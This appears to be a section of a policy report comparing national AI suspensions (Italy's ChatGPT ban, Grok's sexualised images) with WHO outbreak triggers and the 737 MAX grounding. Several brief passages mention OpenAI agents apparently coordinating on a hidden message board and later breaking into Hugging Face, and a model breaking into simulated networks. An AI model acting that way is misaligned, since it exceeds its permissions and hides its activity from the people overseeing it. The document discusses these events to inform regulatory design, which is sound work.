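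None of these measures restricted the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, and Microsoft began offering it on its cloud on January 29, a day before the Italian order. A bank in Milan could therefore use R1 without sending data to China, which largely addressed the privacy complaint. If the complaint had been that R1 helped people break into networks, the order would have had almost no effect, because people could still have used copies hosted elsewhere.

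The harm from Grok, which xAI built into the social network X, was much easier to see. Around the end of 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Five authorities responded within 16 days of one another without a shared trigger.

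| Authority | First step in 2026 | Ground | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | January 10: blocked Grok | Non-consensual sexual images | Began restoring access, with conditions, on February 1 |
| Malaysia | January 11: blocked Grok | Obscene and non-consensual images, some of minors | Restored access on January 23 |
| UK | January 12: opened an investigation | Duties on illegal content and the protection of children | Investigation still open in October |
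| California | January 14: opened an investigation | State laws on sexual images, child abuse material and unfair business practices | Told xAI on January 16 to stop, and to report its steps within five days |
| EU | January 26: opened an investigation | Large platforms' duty to assess and reduce risks | Investigation still open in December |

Indonesia was the first country to deny access to Grok, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Malaysia's regulator had first asked X and xAI for effective safeguards and found their replies inadequate, the German broadcaster DW reported. California's demand covered the sexualised images and any help in making them, but did not require xAI to take Grok offline (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

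X first stopped free users from requesting edits in public replies, but TechSpot found that the desktop site and the separate Grok app still allowed them. On January 14 X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. X also blocked users from generating such images, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by DW. What Grok would produce therefore depended partly on where the user was, because separate laws let X build the narrowest block that each required. A common rule would have removed that difference.

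Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks largely on the basis of X's assurances. The Malaysian regulator met X on January 21 and restored access two days later because X "has confirmed" that the required measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator promised to keep monitoring Grok. Indonesia accepted a written commitment to stronger safeguards, limits on some features and an incident procedure, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026).

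The problem continued after both blocks ended. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Neither report establishes that Malaysians or Indonesians could make such images, but both are reasons to test a fix before accepting it.

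Britain and the EU kept their cases open and never blocked the service. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, and it had not yet issued even a provisional finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The EU case had one enforcer for all 27 countries, so their response was the same by design, but it was slow. The annual risk reports meant to give early warning had already failed before the case began. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The common duty to report risks had little effect while X decided which products to include.

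### What Italian programmers did during the ChatGPT ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the Italian ban as a natural experiment. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared how activity changed in Italy with how it changed over the same days in Austria and France, and attributed the difference to the ban. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

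The 50% fall was in one measure of output and was small in absolute terms. The ban reduced the chance that a user published a finished version of a program on a given day by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of about 2.4%. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Those users' total activity did not change significantly, nor did two broader measures of their output.

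A larger study later replaced this draft and changed the main result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured the four working days after the ban against the same weekdays a week earlier. They found no significant change in overall output. Among less experienced users, defined as those who opened accounts in 2017 or later, the chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users resolved somewhat fewer reported problems.

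ChatGPT's mistakes may have slowed beginners down, or the chatbot may have distracted them. The data don't show which. In contrast to the newer study, *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. These results are too far apart for the Italian case to prove that a short suspension does or doesn't harm productivity.

The evidence that people got around the ban is more consistent. Many used or looked for a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In the 2023 draft, Google's 0-to-100 index of searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day and by about 21 points on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. *Beyond Code* also found a jump in VPN searches,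 which fell back once the ban ended.

These figures don't measure how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. People who searched for a VPN did not necessarily use one, and the index measures interest relative to other searches, so 52 points does not mean that half the country was looking for a VPN. Many employers also forbid VPNs on office computers. Some programmers did not need one because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available.

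The studies are even weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities. They measure the average behaviour of thousands of people doing ordinary work, whereas the risk from a model that helps to build weapons comes from very few people. In the earlier risk calculation, five groups a year attempted an attack. A national block could stop 90% of ordinary users without stopping any of those five, because they have the strongest reason to take ten minutes to set up a VPN. The newer study also ends after four working days, which is too soon to see what a determined group could arrange in a month.

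Users can evade a suspension by going through another country only while the model is still running there. A VPN helped Italians because ChatGPT was still running outside Italy. It would not have helped anyone reach Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the model off worldwide. Likewise, the Frankfurt bank in the running example can use its Seoul branch only while somebody is still serving the model in Seoul.

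### Products that companies delayed, withheld or moved

There are well-documented cases of companies keeping AI products out of a jurisdiction because of its rules.

| Product | What the company did | Rules involved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in about 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU | Data protection; the Irish regulator wanted more information | EU launch in July 2023 |
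| Meta's Llama models that read images | Withheld from the EU from July 2024 | Meta blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment | The Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 licences excluded EU companies |
| Apple Intelligence | Withheld from iPhones in the EU in 2024 | Competition rules for large platforms | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch |

All three cases concern privacy or competition law, and none involves a test for dangerous capabilities. The companies also supplied the reasons for the delays, and they have an interest in making regulation look burdensome. But the delays did happen, and they show that a developer may set launch dates separately for each market, so divergence can begin before any regulator orders a suspension.

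The Llama licence also shows that such a boundary can have gaps. It barred companies based in the EU from using the models directly, but let Europeans use products that others had built on them. The Frankfurt bank, for example, could have bought a service from a Texas firm that ran the model.

Clear cases of companies moving their work to avoid a rule are rarer, and the best one concerns chips. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data. They used the data to train a model on rented servers there, with chips that US export controls kept out of China but not Malaysia. A suspension that covered training in only some countries would invite the same response from developers that could rent computers elsewhere.

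Other claims about developers leaving are predictions. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, warned that developers would abandon the state, but Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, so the warning was never tested. Anthropic and OpenAI are still in San Francisco nearly a year after the milder SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence against the warning because SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model.

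Companies delay and withhold products when rules differ, and at least one has moved its training. Whether they would relocate to escape a safety trigger is unknown. A common trigger would remove the advantage of moving between jurisdictions that had adopted it, but it would make those that had not more attractive.

### Outbreaks and the World Health Organization

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, contain a shared trigger for reporting an outbreak. A government has 48 hours to assess an event and must answer four questions:

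1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing the assessment. For smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus and any new subtype of human influenza, a single case is enough to require notification, whatever the answers to the questions. Gomez and colleagues modelled their criterion for immediate escalation on this single-case rule.

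Notification was fastest when the trigger required little judgment. In April 2009 an American laboratory found a new influenza virus in two children in California, and the United States reported it to WHO on April 18, a day after confirming the second case. WHO learned of the Covid-19 outbreak from a notice that the Wuhan health authorities had posted on December 31, 2019. It asked China for details the next day and received them on January 3, although the regulations require a reply within 24 hours. Nobody yet knew that the cause was a relative of SARS, so officials had to use the four questions, which left more room for delay. The wording of the trigger plausibly mattered, but two outbreaks in two countries can't separate its effect from that of politics.

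The four questions would have been hard to apply to OpenAI's agents. When staff found the message board on June 27, 2026, the event was clearly unexpected but had not yet caused serious harm. A cautious official would have answered yes to the third question because agents with internet access can reach any country, which would have made notice due two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An official who preferred to wait could have answered no.

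Once WHO declares an international emergency, it issues advice on travel, but countries do not always follow it. In August 2014, WHO advised against a general ban on travel to and from the West African countries with Ebola. Rhymer and Speare (2017), in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, found information on 187 countries, of which 58 (31%) imposed stricter measures than WHO advised. Forty-three refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in an affected country, and the other 15 imposed lesser but still substantial restrictions.

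Compliance was worse during Covid-19. WHO declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, without recommending restrictions on travel or trade, and the United States announced an entry ban on most foreigners arriving from China the next day. By February 27, according to WHO, at least 38 countries had taken measures that significantly interfered with travel, counting only those that had reported their measures to it. By April 20, all 217 destinations that the World Tourism Organization tracked had some travel restrictions.

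These figures count departures from WHO advice, which were not necessarily mistakes. Some of the restrictions may have slowed the virus, and the regulations let a country go further than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and explains them. Responses predictably varied, because governments had agreed on when to raise the alarm but had kept the decision about how to respond.

Restrictions can also discourage future reports. South Africa reported the Omicron variant on November 24, 2021, and Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its good laboratory work. A developer that lost its market within a day of reporting a dangerous test result might also conclude that it was being punished for good testing, and its competitors would conclude the same.

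The comparison with AI fails in a few places. Countries that ignored WHO were mostly stricter than it advised, whereas the worry about AI is that some will be more lenient. Closing a border protects the country that closes it, and much of the harm falls on foreigners. Suspending a popular model immediately hurts a country's own businesses, so governments have less reason to rush into it. A virus like Ebola also has no maker who can switch it off, whereas a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so one government can sometimes stop the model by acting alone.

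### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has stronger common rules. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. The country responsible for an aircraft's design must pass safety information to the countries that fly it. But no rule specifies how many crashes should ground an aircraft model everywhere.

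The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted quickly on its duty to share information after the first 737 MAX crash, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018. Nine days later, it sent airlines an emergency directive. The FAA described the symptoms and told pilots how to respond, but it did not name the flight-control software that caused them, and the aircraft kept flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

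China's regulator grounded the model the next day, citing the similarity between the crashes. The EU's regulator followed on March 12. The FAA declined to ground the aircraft that day, stating that its review had found "no systemic performance issues", but did so on March 13 after seeing satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

| Regulator | Grounded | Cleared to fly again | Days between |
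|---|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2, 2021 | 997 |
| EU | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 | 687 |
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 | 616 |

The three regulators grounded the aircraft within two days of one another, but the last cleared it 379 days after the first. Even after that, Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

The regulators disagreed about returning the 737 MAX to service partly because they no longer trusted the same evidence. Before the crashes, other regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of American aircraft. Investigations then revealed how much of the safety work the FAA had delegated to Boeing. The EU's regulator conducted its own review and test flights, and added a few conditions to the American ones. China wanted approved design changes, properly trained pilots and clear conclusions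 from both crash investigations. Its poor trade relations with the United States may also have influenced its position, although it gave only technical reasons.

Mutual recognition therefore failed just when it would have saved the most time. The same could happen if countries relied on the AI institute in a model's home country to test it for everyone. If a suspended model had previously passed that institute's test, foreign regulators would have good reason to ask for another, and each might choose a different test.

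Hardly anyone could evade the grounding of the 737 MAX. An airliner is large, has a registration number and needs permission to land, so an airline could not have flown passengers on one in secret. Each new ban also made the aircraft less useful in countries that still allowed it, because it had fewer places to fly. An AI model is easier to hide, and a ban in Germany doesn't make it any less useful in South Korea. The ban may even send more customers there.

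A test result is also less persuasive than a crash. By March 12 everyone knew that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months. When a model breaks into four simulated networks, nobody is hurt, and its maker may be the only one who knows. Aircraft designs also change slowly enough for a regulator to spend 20 months on one, but a frontier model might be obsolete by then, so taking that long would in effect withdraw it permanently.

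### Where common triggers made a difference

The evidence that shared triggers help is strongest for faster notification. The 2009 influenza report and the FAA's 2018 directive both went out within days, under duties that specified who had to tell whom. Neither case has a control group, and officials might have shared the information anyway. For AI, the closest equivalent to a case of smallpox is the theft of a model's weights, which a company can establish from its own records. "Loss of control" is vaguer, like WHO's term "serious", and a list of concrete events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, would leave less room for dispute.

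Common triggers did much less to align first responses. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX at almost the same time without an agreed threshold, and five authorities reacted to Grok within 16 days without a common law. In both cases the harm was public and easy to understand. The harm from ChatGPT's use of personal data was neither, and Italy acted alone under a law that all its neighbours shared. Visible harm seems to explain the timing of responses better than shared rules do, but it doesn't explain the choice of measure. Some authorities blocked Grok, while others investigated it or sent a letter.

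Supporters of shared triggers could reasonably reply that AI needs them because a dangerous test result produces no photographs or wreckage to alarm the public. An agreed threshold would have to prompt action instead, as public alarm did in the other cases. They may be right, but none of these cases tests that argument. The Ebola figures suggest that the threshold would need to specify a response, because nearly a third of countries departed from advice that left the final decision to them.

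WHO's advice could not make countries reopen their borders on the same day, and even with aviation's detailed standards, authorities lifted their suspensions more than a year apart. If authorities lifted an AI suspension at different times, users could again evade the longer one. Suppose the European and Korean authorities suspend the hypothetical company's model on the same Monday, but Seoul clears it after two weeks and Brussels after 12. The Frankfurt bank can then use the model through its Seoul branch for ten weeks, although both authorities kept their promise to suspend. Governments that agree on a trigger should therefore also agree in advance on the retest and who runs it. Italy's published conditions for ChatGPT are a better model for this than Malaysia's reliance on X's assurances.

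Evasion depended more on the product than on the rules. Airlines couldn't hide an aircraft, but Italians could get around the restriction with a VPN, and R1 users could keep using the model if they had a copy of the weights. A shared trigger helps against VPN use if it covers every country from which the developer serves the model, or if the developer's home government can stop the model at its source. It does little about weights that are already public, and it doesn't stop customers from switching to a similar, untested model, as the Italian programmers could have done by opening Copilot.
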